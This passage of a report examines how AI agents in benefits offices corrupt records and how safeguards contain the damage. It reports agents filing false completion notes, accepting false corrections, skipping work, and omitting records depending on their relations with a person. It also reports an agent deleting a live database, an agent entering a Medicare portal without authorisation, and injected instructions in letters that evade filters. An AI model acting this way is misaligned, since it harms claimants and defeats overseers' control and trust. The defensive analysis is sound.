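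| August summary, based on July's | Someone generates it again, after July's | The new version draws on the old July summary |

Even correcting the note can go wrong. If the caseworker adds a new note and leaves the old one in place, a search may return only the old one. But an auditor may need the old note to see what the office believed when it sent the letter, so the office should keep it, mark it as superseded, link it to the new one, and exclude it from ordinary searches and from anything it gives to a model.

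The order of the other repairs matters too. If the office generates a new summary while the July summary and the letter are still in the model's input, the model will have one document with the correct employer and two that wrongly name a new one. It may repeat the majority version, which would put the mistake back in the file with a later date than the correction.

Software can prevent much of this if every generated document stores a list of its sources and their versions. When someone corrects the interview note, the software uses these lists to find the July summary, then the letter, the report and the August summary that drew on it. It flags each one for review and blocks its use until someone has dealt with it. The method fails wherever a person has retyped a sentence or pasted it without its link. It also can't trace copies held outside the institution. The debt adviser uses a separate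 system, where another model may already have summarised the report, so someone has to send the adviser the correction and ask for confirmation that it has been made.

An office can test this before a claimant depends on it. Staff can put a distinctive false statement about a dummy claimant's job in a test file, let the usual tools summarise the file and draft letters from it, and then correct the original note. A week later, they can search every system for the statement and paraphrases of it, and ask a model what the dummy claimant's job is.

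## Changing records and triggering action

A false statement in a case file can do no harm for months if nobody relies on it. An agent that can change awards and send letters may act on it within minutes. Suppose the office in the invented housing-support case runs such an agent whenever someone enters a new income figure.

### From a late entry to a demand for money

On 5 July a clerk enters the £1,240 row, and the office's software starts the agent. The model's input contains an instruction to review the claim and a list of the tools it can call. The agent then takes seven steps.

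1. It asks the database for the most recently entered income and gets £1,240.
2. It plans the work: recalculate the support, change the award, recover any overpayment and inform the claimant.
3. It sends £1,240 to a calculation tool, which applies the rule of 50 pence in the pound and returns a reduction of £620 a month. The reduction in force is £490.
4. It sets the reduction to £620 from 1 August, and the database replies that it has updated one row.
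5. The office has already paid June and July with the smaller reduction, so the agent records an overpayment of £130 for each month, a debt of £260.
6. It fills in the standard overpayment letter and puts it in the print queue.
7. It closes the review with the note "Award corrected and claimant informed."

The model chooses each step based on earlier results, but in this run those results confirm only that the tools worked, not that £1,240 is the claimant's current income. The agent never opens the interview note that would have given it reason to check. The new debt also starts another workflow, which will deduct £50 a month from September unless the claimant replies.

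| Effect | Can the office reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Higher reduction on the award | Yes, before the August payment, if the system kept the old value |
| Debt of £260 | Yes, but the office must refund any deductions |
| Letter in the print queue | Yes, until the post leaves |
| Letter delivered | No, although a second letter can withdraw the demand |
| August payment £130 too low | Partly: the office can pay the difference, but the rent may already be late |
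| Debt reported to another agency | Only if that agency corrects its own copy |

The database entries are the easiest effects to reverse. The claimant feels the others more, and time makes most of them worse.

### How much of a document survives repeated editing

In step 4 the agent changed one field, but an agent that rewrites a whole document, such as a care plan or a ledger, can damage the parts it was supposed to leave alone. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this damage with DELEGATE-52, a test containing 310 sets of real documents from 52 subject areas, including accounting, recipes, crystallography and music notation.

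Normally an expert would have to check each edited document. The researchers avoided this by asking for an edit and then for its reverse. In one task, a model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a fresh session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original. Software converts both versions into structured data and scores their similarity from 0 to 1:

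RS@*k* = sim(*s*, ŝ)

Here *s* is the original document and ŝ is the version returned after *k* interactions, or *k*/2 pairs of edits. Reordering a recipe's ingredients carries no penalty, but changing 200 g of butter to 800 g carries a large one. Each run consists of ten pairs of edits (20 interactions), and nobody corrects anything during the run.

| Model | Retained after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large loss |
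|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96% |

The three leading models lost an average of about 25% of the content, and the average across all 19 models was about half. A large loss in the table is a drop in the score of at least ten percentage points after a single pair of edits. These large losses account for about 80% of the damage.

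Gemini 3.1 Pro retained 80.9% of the document after ten pairs of edits. If every pair had destroyed the same 3.2%, it would have retained 0.968¹⁰, or about 72%. Errors therefore accumulate more slowly than a constant rate of loss implies, probably because some documents and edits are much harder than others. Gemini had a large loss in the first pair of edits in 6.5% of runs. At that rate for every pair and every document, 49% of runs would have had one by the end, but only 38% did. If a document gets through the first few edits without a large loss, the model can probably handle it. Losses still continue over longer runs, and GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7% when Laban and colleagues extended the runs to 100 interactions.

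Most edits do little damage, so an office that checked only a handful could easily conclude that the model was safe. Weaker models did damage mostly by deleting content, which software can detect by counting rows or paragraphs before and after. The leading models mostly altered content instead, which counting would miss because a ledger with one wrong amount has the same number of rows as a correct one.

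GPT-5.4 did worse with longer documents. After 20 interactions, it retained 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), but only 59.9% of those ten times as long. Removing related documents that the task did not need raised its score on the main test from 71.5% to 77.8%. Case files tend to be long and full of letters unrelated to the change being made.

Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models a basic harness, meaning the software around a model that lets it read files, write files and run code. All four did worse, by an average of six points. GPT-5.4 lost about three, partly because it still wrote files out by hand about half the time instead of using a program, which can change one line and leave the rest alone. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* replies that the harness does not represent production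 systems, which can add checks and specialised tools. That is a fair objection to reading the 25% as a forecast for any particular product. But Microsoft gives no scores for a better harness, so its reply doesn't show how much of the damage one would prevent.

Results depended heavily on the document's format. Of the 19 models, 17 edited Python files with almost no loss, and database schemas, which describe the structure of a database, also suffered relatively little. The best model reached 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. A benefits office can limit such losses by never letting the agent rewrite a record. If the agent has to call a tool that accepts one field of the record and one new value, ordinary software leaves everything else unchanged. The agent can still supply the wrong value, as in step 4.

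The newest model in the test dates from March 2026. OpenAI's models had improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in the previous 16 months, so current models very probably do better, but other tests suggest that the problem remains. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) measured how much models changed code beyond what a repair needed. Explicitly asking GPT-5.5 for a minimal edit nearly halved the excess, and its success rate rose from 82.3% to 83.3%. *DocOps* (2026) tested agents on office documents, where an edit could look right on the page even though the agent had broken a formula or lost a hidden sheet. The most common fault was failing to check whether the finished document meant what the task required.

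### Grading the final state of the database

Many tests of agents now score only what the agent did. A second model plays a customer, the agent talks to it and calls tools, and software then compares the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced. In the housing-support case, the software would find a reduction of £620 instead of £490 and a debt that should not exist, so the run would fail regardless of the agent's closing note.

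τ-bench, which the customer-service company Sierra introduced in 2024, established this method with simulated shops and airlines. According to Gruenbaum and colleagues, its creators traced most failures to mistakes in reasoning about the database and not to the conversation. Leading models now pass more than 80% of tasks of this kind. The answer keys were themselves unreliable, as they were for database queries. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and contradictory policies, so an agent could fail by doing the right thing.

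A harder version is closer to benefits work because the agent must find the rules before applying them. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) describes a simulated bank with 698 documents on products and internal procedures. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge* page, a typical task draws on about 19 of them and needs nine or ten tool calls. In one task, a customer disputes a transaction and also wants a higher credit limit. The two policies interact, so handling the requests in the wrong order leaves the database in the wrong state. *Learning on the Job* (2026) counts 97 tasks, and ordinary software can grade all but one of them without using another model as a judge.

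The main measure is pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task. For *N* tasks, with independent attempts and a chance *pᵢ* of success on task *i*, it is

pass^*k* = (1/*N*) × Σ *pᵢᵏ*

An agent that succeeds at each task 90% of the time has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43).

| Model on the banking tasks | One attempt | All four attempts |
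|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, best at launch in March 2026 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5, best in Sierra's later update | 37.4% | 20.6% |

If GPT-5.5 had the 37.4% chance in the second row on every task, it would succeed four times in a row on only 2% of them. The actual figure is ten times higher, so the model must solve some tasks reliably and fail others almost every time. This pattern is useful to an office. If its own tests show that an agent always fails on files with late entries, the office can send those files to staff, which it could not do if the failures were random.

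Scores have since risen. In independent tests by Artificial Analysis, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max scored 51.3% on a newer version, τ³-Banking, the best result so far, and two other models were within a point of it. The best agent still fails about half the tasks. Better search would not fix all of these failures, because even models given the right documents reached only about 40% when the benchmark launched.

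Sierra also found that many agents did everything the customer had asked and then took extra actions, such as filing a fraud dispute when replacing a lost card. In a benefits office, an agent asked only to update an income figure might also start recovering a debt. Comparing databases catches these extra actions if they alter the database. It would miss an agent sending a letter twice or opening a neighbour's file, unless the test also logged letters and reads.

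There is less evidence about agents that change business or health records. Gruenbaum and colleagues' test of business systems blocks any attempt to change data, so the scores do not measure how well a model would update a customer's account. In medicine, *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts systems into four levels. At the highest, an agent gathers earlier results, drafts an order and places it in a queue for a clinician to sign. Most medical benchmarks test only whether a model can answer questions, and a model can answer every exam question about a drug correctly and still order it for the wrong patient.

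### What the agent leaves out of the record

State-based grading works because the test's designers know what the database should contain. In everyday work an agent can often decide whether something is worth recording, and a missing entry is as hard to notice as an omission from a summary.

*RelLedger* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's past relations with a person influence its choice to write a message to a record shared with other agents. The agent received a report of an event involving the person, an estimate of the risk and a fixed message. It could write the message to the record or finish the task without writing it. Only the history changed: the agent and the person had got on well, had been in conflict or were strangers. The study covered five models and produced 302,764 valid results.

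Claude Sonnet 5 recorded a factual notice 62 percentage points more often after conflict than after friendly dealings, but its gap was about one point when the message was a warning about working with the person. GPT-5.6 Sol's gap on the factual notice was under two points.

The researchers then built 24 workflows for a simulated one-person company, in which agents used tools to look up customer histories and update a ledger. Claude showed the opposite tendency here, and strained relations made it 37.5 percentage points less likely to write to the ledger. In one workflow, someone had dismissed an unusual login without ordering a review of the account. Claude recorded this in all three runs with a warm history, but in only one of three with a strained history. A second agent, which could see only the ledger, ordered a review in two of the three warm cases and in none of the strained ones.

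The test covered only twenty-four workflows, and nobody has run it on welfare files. The reversal is the most worrying result, because an office could not correct for a bias whose direction depends on the set-up. Files on people who have complained, appealed or argued with staff contain this kind of history. If such a claimant phones to report shorter working hours, an agent should be as likely to record the call as it would be for anyone else.

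The gaps became small when Huang and colleagues told the agents what each mistake would cost. With explicit costs, the best policy is to report an event when its probability exceeds

*q** = *c*_FP / (*c*_FP + *c*_FN)

where *c*_FP is the cost of a false alarm and *c*_FN the cost of missing a real event. If missing one is four times as costly, the agent should report anything with a probability above 20%. For many facts an office can do without the calculation and remove the discretion. It could require an entry for every reported change in hours, income or household.

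### When the agent's report is wrong

The closing note in the housing-support run, "Award corrected and claimant informed", was false. The award was now wrong, and the letter to the claimant was still in the print queue. A manager who counted closed reviews would count this one as a success.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied a related failure, in which a user wrongly tells an agent that its correct work contains a mistake. In one task, a finance worker pastes in a claim that the approved dollar-to-euro exchange rate has moved from 0.92 to 0.88. The company's records show 0.92 and specify that only an external treasury feed can show a later change. GPT-5.6 Sol told a second agent to make the edit, then checked that nothing else in the file had changed. It told the user that the file now matched the live treasury figure, although neither agent had looked at the feed.

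GPT-5.6 Sol accepted a false accusation and damaged correct work in 35% of runs across the experiment. When it checked the exchange rate, it compared the file with the instruction instead of the evidence. A benefits agent could fail in the same way if a caseworker wrongly insisted that the current income was £1,240. It would replace the correct figure and confirm that the new one had saved.

Agents also skip work, as GPT-5.5 did when it answered Sourati and colleagues' questions without opening the data. Checking the end result doesn't always expose this. In DELEGATE-52, a model that ignored both instructions would have returned a perfect copy of the original, so Laban and colleagues had to confirm separately that the models had attempted the edits. An office that checks only for damage would likewise find no fault with an agent that closed every review without changing anything.

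### A live database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes the founder, Jeremy Crane, who wrote that a single command also deleted the backups stored with the database. The outage lasted 30 hours.

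Railway, the company that hosted the database, published its own account. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that nobody had told the agent to delete anything. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and chose deletion as a step towards fixing it. It found an access token on the user's computer. The token, which works like a password for software, gave it far more access than the task needed. Users who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but the agent sent its command directly to Railway's programming interface, which deleted the database immediately.

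Crane at first believed that the newest recoverable backup was three months old, according to a copy of his post on Readwise. Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere, and Tom's Hardware reported that the company restored the data, apparently in full, so some early accounts greatly overstated the permanent loss. A benefits office that lost its payment data for 30 hours could still miss a payment run, leaving claimants without money while engineers looked for a backup.

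Other cases have ended worse. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026) reported in July that an agent running Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test copy. The agent acknowledged its mistake, but backups restored only part of the data. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents did harm without any attacker. The rate of such cases is unknown because nobody knows how many agents ran safely over the same period.

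After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. The software now marks a database for deletion but keeps the data if someone cancels within that time. The delay would have made the same mistake almost harmless, even with the same model.

### Building actions that the office can reverse

A benefits office can apply the same idea to awards, debts and letters. The simplest change is to have the agent prepare a draft instead of acting. It would submit one list of proposed changes, showing the reduction rising from £490 to £620, the debt of £260 and the text of the letter, with both income rows attached. Nothing would take effect until someone approved the list. Railway's customers already review changes to their systems this way. Staff may not notice the wrong income, so the remaining safeguards should work even when nobody does.

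**Transactions.** A database transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. Without one, a crash after step 5 would leave the claimant with a debt and no letter explaining it. In simplified form, the transaction could look like this:

```sql
BEGIN;

UPDATE award
SET monthly_reduction = 620, version = 8
WHERE claimant_id = 4471 AND version = 7;

INSERT INTO debt (claimant_id, amount)
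VALUES (4471, 260);

INSERT INTO letter_queue (claimant_id, template, send_after)
VALUES (4471, 'overpayment', CURRENT_DATE + 2);

COMMIT;
```

The version number protects against simultaneous changes. If a caseworker altered the award while the agent was working, the version would already be 8, and the first command would change no rows. The database does not treat that as an error, so the surrounding program has to count the changed rows and cancel the whole group of commands if there are none. A transaction cannot recall a posted letter, so this one only adds the letter to a queue, and a separate program prints it two days later unless someone cancels it. The transaction would still succeed if the income were wrong.

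**Value limits.** The office could let the agent change an award by no more than £50 a month and forbid it to create debts. The agent would then have to refer the £130 change to a caseworker. It could still make three changes of £45 in separate runs, so the limit should apply to the total for each claimant over a year. The office also needs a limit across all claimants, because an agent could wrongly take £40 a month from 2,000 people, £80,000 a month in total, without exceeding the individual limit. Limits on reductions should be tighter than limits on increases, since people on low incomes can rarely wait for a correction.

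**Duplicate protection.** Suppose the debt system records the £260, but the network fails before its reply reaches the agent. The agent receives an error message and tries again, and the claimant now owes £520. Some commands, such as "set the reduction to £620", are safe to repeat because the result is the same each time. For commands that are not, such as "increase the reduction by £130", the workflow should attach an identifier built from the claim, the event and the action, such as "4471, income entry of 5 July, create debt". The debt system stores each identifier it has handled, and if one arrives again, it returns the original result without creating another debt.

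If the model makes up a new identifier for each attempt, the system will treat a retry as a new request. If the identifier contains only the claim number, the system will reject a later, genuine debt on the same claim as a duplicate.

**Rollback.** To undo the award change, the office should add a new entry that restores £490 and keep the mistaken one, marked as reversed. Restoring a copy of the file from 5 July instead is dangerous. If a caseworker had increased the support on 20 July because the claimant had a baby, the old copy would wipe out that increase. The software therefore needs to track which changes the agent's run made and which later changes depend on them. It should also cancel the deductions planned for September and produce a second letter, because the claimant still has the first.

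**Independent checks of the final state.** Before the letter leaves the queue, a separate program with no language model in it should check the agent's changes. It finds the income with the latest effective date up to today, which is £980, and halves it. The result of £490 does not match the new reduction of £620, so the program holds the letter and reverses the changes. It should also compare the database before and after the run, and raise an alarm if anything changed other than the award, the debt and the letter queue. The income check is useful only if it doesn't reuse the agent's query, which picks the most recently entered row and would confirm £620.

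An AI edit can pass automatic checks without fully fixing the fault it was meant to repair. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes a tool that repairs AI-drafted research papers with small edits. It keeps an edit only if the paper still compiles into a finished document and passes another automatic check. Otherwise, it restores the old text. In a trial with 192 jobs, an improved instruction to the model reduced the share of jobs without an acceptable edit from 25% to zero. But only 84.9% of the accepted edits fully repaired the fault, while the rest produced a valid document that still had a problem. It is unclear whether the method works as well on other kinds of record.

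Checks can also block correct work. *Agent Mesh* (2026), which examines agent actions that are unsafe to repeat, describes an example from a software system. A safeguard limited an agent to the files named in a diagnosis of a fault. The diagnosis was wrong, so the agent could not read the file that contained the fault, and it took 107 turns without making one accepted change. In a benefits office, a limit of £50 would also delay the correct decision for someone whose income had risen by £260 a month, and that person would owe another £130 for every month the case waited. The office should count how many blocked changes turn out to be correct and how long they wait, and adjust the limits when the delays start to create debts.

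## Access rights and untrusted text inside records

An agent can open only the records that its account allows, so an office that sets one up has to decide which account the agent will use. The choice affects which files the agent can read and whose name an investigator later finds next to a mistake.

### Whose account the agent uses

| Account | What the agent can open | Who appears responsible |
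|---|---|---|
| The employee's | Everything that employee can open | The employee, even for files they never saw |
| A shared service account | Usually anything that any user of the tool might need | The tool, whoever made the request |
| The agent's own | Whatever the office has granted that agent | The agent, with no sign of who asked |

The easiest arrangement is to let the agent use the caseworker's account, which gives it no more access than a person the office already trusts. But that access is often wider than the caseworker needs on a given day, since they may have to cover for a colleague. Offices rely on training, discipline and lack of time to keep staff out of other people's files, and lack of time doesn't limit an agent in the same way. If a caseworker asks whether other claimants have the same problem, the agent might open 400 files in a few minutes, all under the caseworker's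 name. This also weakens a common check on staff, in which managers look for employees who open unusually many files.

Suppose an office allows only two managers to open the file of a claimant who also works there, and another caseworker asks the assistant to summarise it. If the assistant connects through a service account (an account that belongs to a piece of software) that can open everything, the database returns the restricted file. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. The software around the model has to check the caseworker's rights before every request, because the model may fail to follow an instruction to respect them.

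An account of the agent's own has the same gap unless the office combines it with the employee's rights and the limits of the task:

allowed = *A* ∩ *E* ∩ *T*

Here *A* is what the office lets this agent open, *E* is what the employee can open, and *T* is what the task needs. In the housing-support case, the office might let the agent read income rows, awards and interview notes on any claim. The caseworker can open every unrestricted claim at one office, and the task concerns only claimant 4471. The agent can therefore read only that claimant's income rows, award and interview notes. The log should name both the agent and the caseworker.

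Some runs start without a request from an employee. The late income entry, for example, triggered the run that produced the £260 debt. The clerk who made the entry did not know that a debt would follow and should not appear to have created the debt. The office needs to name a manager who is accountable for such runs.

### Access for one task

Under the principle of least privilege, a person or program should have only the access its work requires. The token that the PocketOS agent found violated this principle. A benefits office could instead issue a token when a review opens, make it valid only for claimant 4471, and cancel it when the review closes. If the agent then requested claimant 4417's record by mistake, it would get an error message. With wider access, it would get a stranger's income, and the mistake might go unnoticed.

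The office can also use separate programs to read records and to change them. The agent that reads the file can propose changes but has no permission to make them. A second program, which contains no language model, has permission to change awards. It accepts only a claimant number, a field name and a new value, so letters and interview notes never reach it.

Narrow access can be hard to set up. An old system may allow access to the whole database or to none of it, in which case the office has to build another program to screen requests and refuse those that aren't allowed. Some refusals will also be wrong. For example, a partner's earnings may affect the housing support, but the token does not cover the partner's separate file. A hurried administrator may respond by permanently opening all files to all agents. It would be better to let the agent request the partner's file and to add it for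 that run only.

### Combining records

Access rules usually deal with one system at a time, but two records that are harmless separately can reveal something sensitive when combined. Latanya Sweeney described the classic demonstration in *k-anonymity* (2002). A Massachusetts agency had released hospital data on state employees without their names, but with each patient's postcode, birth date and sex. Sweeney bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20. Six people on it had the state governor's birth date, three of those were men, and only one of the three lived in his postcode, so Sweeney could identify his hospital record.

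Inside a public body, an agent that combines records can put someone in danger. Suppose a woman has left a violent partner. The benefits system withholds her new address, but another system records a travel refund and a third lists her child's new school. Together, these records show roughly where she lives. An employee with access to all three systems could always have worked this out with a reason to look and an hour to spend. An agent asked for a full history of the household could do so without being asked to find her, and include the answer in a summary. If the couple once claimed benefits jointly, the former partner might be able to obtain that summary.

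An office with ten systems has 45 possible pairs of systems and 120 possible groups of three, too many for anyone to review. The sensible default is to let each run open only one system, plus any others that someone has approved for that type of task. Data protection law also restricts the reuse of personal data, but a technical limit applies even when nobody has considered the law.

### When a record contains instructions

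People outside the office write much of a case file, which may include emails from a landlord, letters from an employer and documents the claimant has uploaded. The software puts this text into the model's input along with the office's instructions, and the model processes it all as one stream. Developers train models to give the office's instructions priority, but this training does not guarantee that they will.

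Text in a record can mislead a model even when nobody intends harm. Suppose an employer's letter ends, "Please disregard our June statement and update your records to £1,240." The payroll clerk who wrote it may have looked up the wrong employee. A caseworker would treat the sentence as a claim to check, but a model might follow it as an instruction. When someone plants such text deliberately, security specialists call it prompt injection.

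Britain's National Cyber Security Centre compared prompt injection with an older attack on databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). In SQL injection, a database mistakes data for commands. Programmers largely solved this by sending the two separately, so that the database never treats text typed into a form as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation, and the centre warned that prompt injection may never be fully solved. It recommends designing systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

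How often these attacks succeed depends on how many tries an outsider gets. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from a test by the security company Gray Swan that used only strong attacks. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of a hundred succeeded 63% of the time. The leading models from OpenAI and Google at the time did worse. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would have succeeded 99% of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰), so the model must have been much more vulnerable in some situations than in others. These figures are a year old, and newer models are probably more resistant. But anyone can write to a benefits office as often as they like, so a buyer should ask for the success rate after many attempts.

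### Why a filter is not enough

Many products add a filter, a program that screens documents for suspicious text before the model reads them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, including filters. For most of them, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks got through. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A filter's score on a fixed set of known attacks is therefore a poor guide to how well it will stop an attacker who adapts to it.

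False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose an office receives 100,000 documents a month, ten of them hostile, and a filter catches nine of the ten while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Staff would have to check about 1,009 flagged documents to find the nine, and the tenth hostile document would still reach the model. The employer's letter would be a hard case for any filter, because its last sentence is a normal thing to write to a benefits office.

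A filter on incoming post also misses text that has already been carried into other records. If a model's summary repeats the employer's request without saying who made it, the next model may treat it as the office's own instruction. Provenance labels reduce this risk if software attaches them and the model cannot remove them.

Filters are still worth having because they stop careless attempts with little effort. The damage from the remaining attempts depends on what the agent can do. The programmer Simon Willison argued in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that data theft becomes possible when an agent can read private data, is exposed to outsiders' text and can send information out. A benefits agent can hardly do its job without the private data and the letters, so the office has to control what the agent can send. If the agent can only propose a letter to the address on file,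 hostile text cannot make it email the claimant's history to a stranger. If its access token covers only one claimant, it cannot collect anyone else's history either.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach further. One model plans the steps from the user's request and has no access to the documents. Another reads the documents but has no tools, so it can only return pieces of information, such as an income figure. Ordinary software tracks where each piece came from and checks it against a policy before any tool uses it. The system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test of agents, against 84% for one without the protection, a loss worth accepting for work on people's benefits.

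It does not ensure that the information is true. The employer's letter could still supply the figure of £1,240, which the agent could propose as the current income. But the letter could not add a step to the plan, and the office would know that the figure came from a letter.

### The Medicare statistics portal

An agent can also exceed its authority even when no text has misled it, because it is trying to finish its task. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website of Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent for its own training and evaluation, without the agency's permission or knowledge.

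The agent had a harmless task, which was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). It had trouble finding the published figures. It then tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare before turning to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, according to documents tabled in parliament and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

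The agent retrieved public and non-public files from the portal. In an email to the agency, OpenAI described the non-public material as parts of internal program files and settings, along with a list of files. The agent had also created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient-level records or personal information. According to the government, the portal is separate from the systems that hold Medicare claims, payments and personal details, and this separation limited the damage the agent could do.

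The accounts differ on whether the agent accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. The September email reported no evidence that it had, but EconoTimes reported in October that, according to OpenAI, the agent had obtained some. OpenAI may have learned more in between. An agency should change its credentials even if the first notice it receives reports no evidence that they were accessed.

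| Australian date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the incident | 97 |

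Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June, while the tabled documents put it at about 4 to 5am on 19 June in eastern Australia. Both dates can be right, because it was then late morning on 18 June in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. No official has given this explanation, but the dates for the company's apology differ in the same way. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) is dated 28 September, and Australian media reported that it was published on the 29th.

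Services Australia apparently learned of the access only from OpenAI. Evidence of what the agent had done existed from June, but nobody looked at it until August, when OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. The company was doing that review because its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The review also linked its models to activity at the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, Coker (2026) quotes the security researcher Ax Sharma, who warned that organisations running their own agents should assume they would miss such behaviour too unless they monitor agents as they work.

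OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell the agency. It wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The email arrived at 2.42am and waited almost 36 hours. The agency's security team began testing the report after the weekend, on Monday 14 September. On Tuesday it confirmed the weakness and reported it to the Australian Cyber Security Centre. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard nine days after the email. The agency could have moved faster, but 83 of the 88 days between the access and the confirmation had passed before OpenAI wrote to it.

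OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in the affected research environments and expanded its monitoring. If the research agent had been restricted to an approved list of public sites from the start, it would probably have failed to find the skin-medicine figures and done no harm. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that government officials began moving sensitive Medicare data to new platforms. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) adds that departments had to urgently review the security of their outdated systems.

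In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, whose full report it has not published. One recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). This does not yet oblige any company to report incidents. Ministers also plan a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The law should set a deadline in hours, counted from when the company first records the incident, which in this case was no later than 12 August. Meanwhile, agencies can publish a contact for urgent security reports and have someone on duty at all hours to read them.

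## Audit trails: reconstructing what the system did

Services Australia learned that an agent had entered its Medicare statistics portal only because OpenAI had kept records of its own test runs and eventually looked through them. A public body that runs its own agents needs similar records. An audit trail is the stored evidence that lets someone later reconstruct what a system read, did and was permitted to do.

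Most databases already log changes. In the invented housing-support case, the log might contain this line:

| Time | Account | Field | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July, 14:02 | Housing agent | Claimant 4471, monthly reduction | £490 | £620 |

This line might be enough if a caseworker had made the change, because an investigator could ask the caseworker why. But a language model has no memory of the run, so if asked, it will generate a new explanation from whatever is in its input.

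This line does not show that the agent sorted the income rows by date of entry, received only the £1,240 figure and never opened the interview note. The mistake began with a read, and conventional logs usually record only changes.

### What the office needs to keep

| What to keep | In the housing-support run | What it helps an investigator find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The exact version, not only the product name | Which other runs used the same model |
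| Instructions | The request to review the claim and the list of tools | Whether the office asked for what happened |
| Records as they stood when read | Both income rows on 5 July | Whether the file was wrong or the agent misused it |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | The query ending in `LIMIT 1`, and its result, 1240 | Where the wrong figure came from |
| Retries and refusals | A second attempt to create the debt | Why a claimant has two debts |
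| Approvals | Who approved what, and when | Whether a person accepted the change |
| Final state | A reduction of £620, a debt of £260 and a letter in the queue | What the office has to reverse |

The log has to record the model's version because a supplier can replace the model without changing the product's name. It also has to contain the model's output, because an investigator can't recover that by running the agent again. Rabanser and colleagues found that a model may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. The investigator can still reproduce a query's result by rerunning the stored query on the stored rows, because ordinary software returns the same result each time.

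Suppose a caseworker fixes the claim in August by deleting the £1,240 row. Anyone who opens the file afterwards sees only £980 and can't tell how the agent arrived at £620. A database that keeps old versions of its rows avoids this problem.

The software around the model should write the log, because the model's own account can be false. In this run, the model's closing note was false.

### Five conditions for an audit

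In a paper from April, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, ask what an auditor needs in order to reach a verdict that can withstand a challenge. They write the verdict as

*V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*)

A verdict specifies an action (*s*), its context (*c*), whether it complied with a stated rule (*ν*), who or what was responsible (*r*), and how well the evidence is protected against alteration (*σ*). Each part depends on a different property of the system.

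The auditor first needs action recoverability: the log must contain every action that matters, in enough detail to reconstruct it. Nian and colleagues measure the share of actions that appear in the log and, separately, the share of necessary fields that the log keeps for each action. A log could score perfectly on the first measure by listing all seven steps of the housing-support run, but if it omitted the text of the query, the auditor could not use it to find the sort order.

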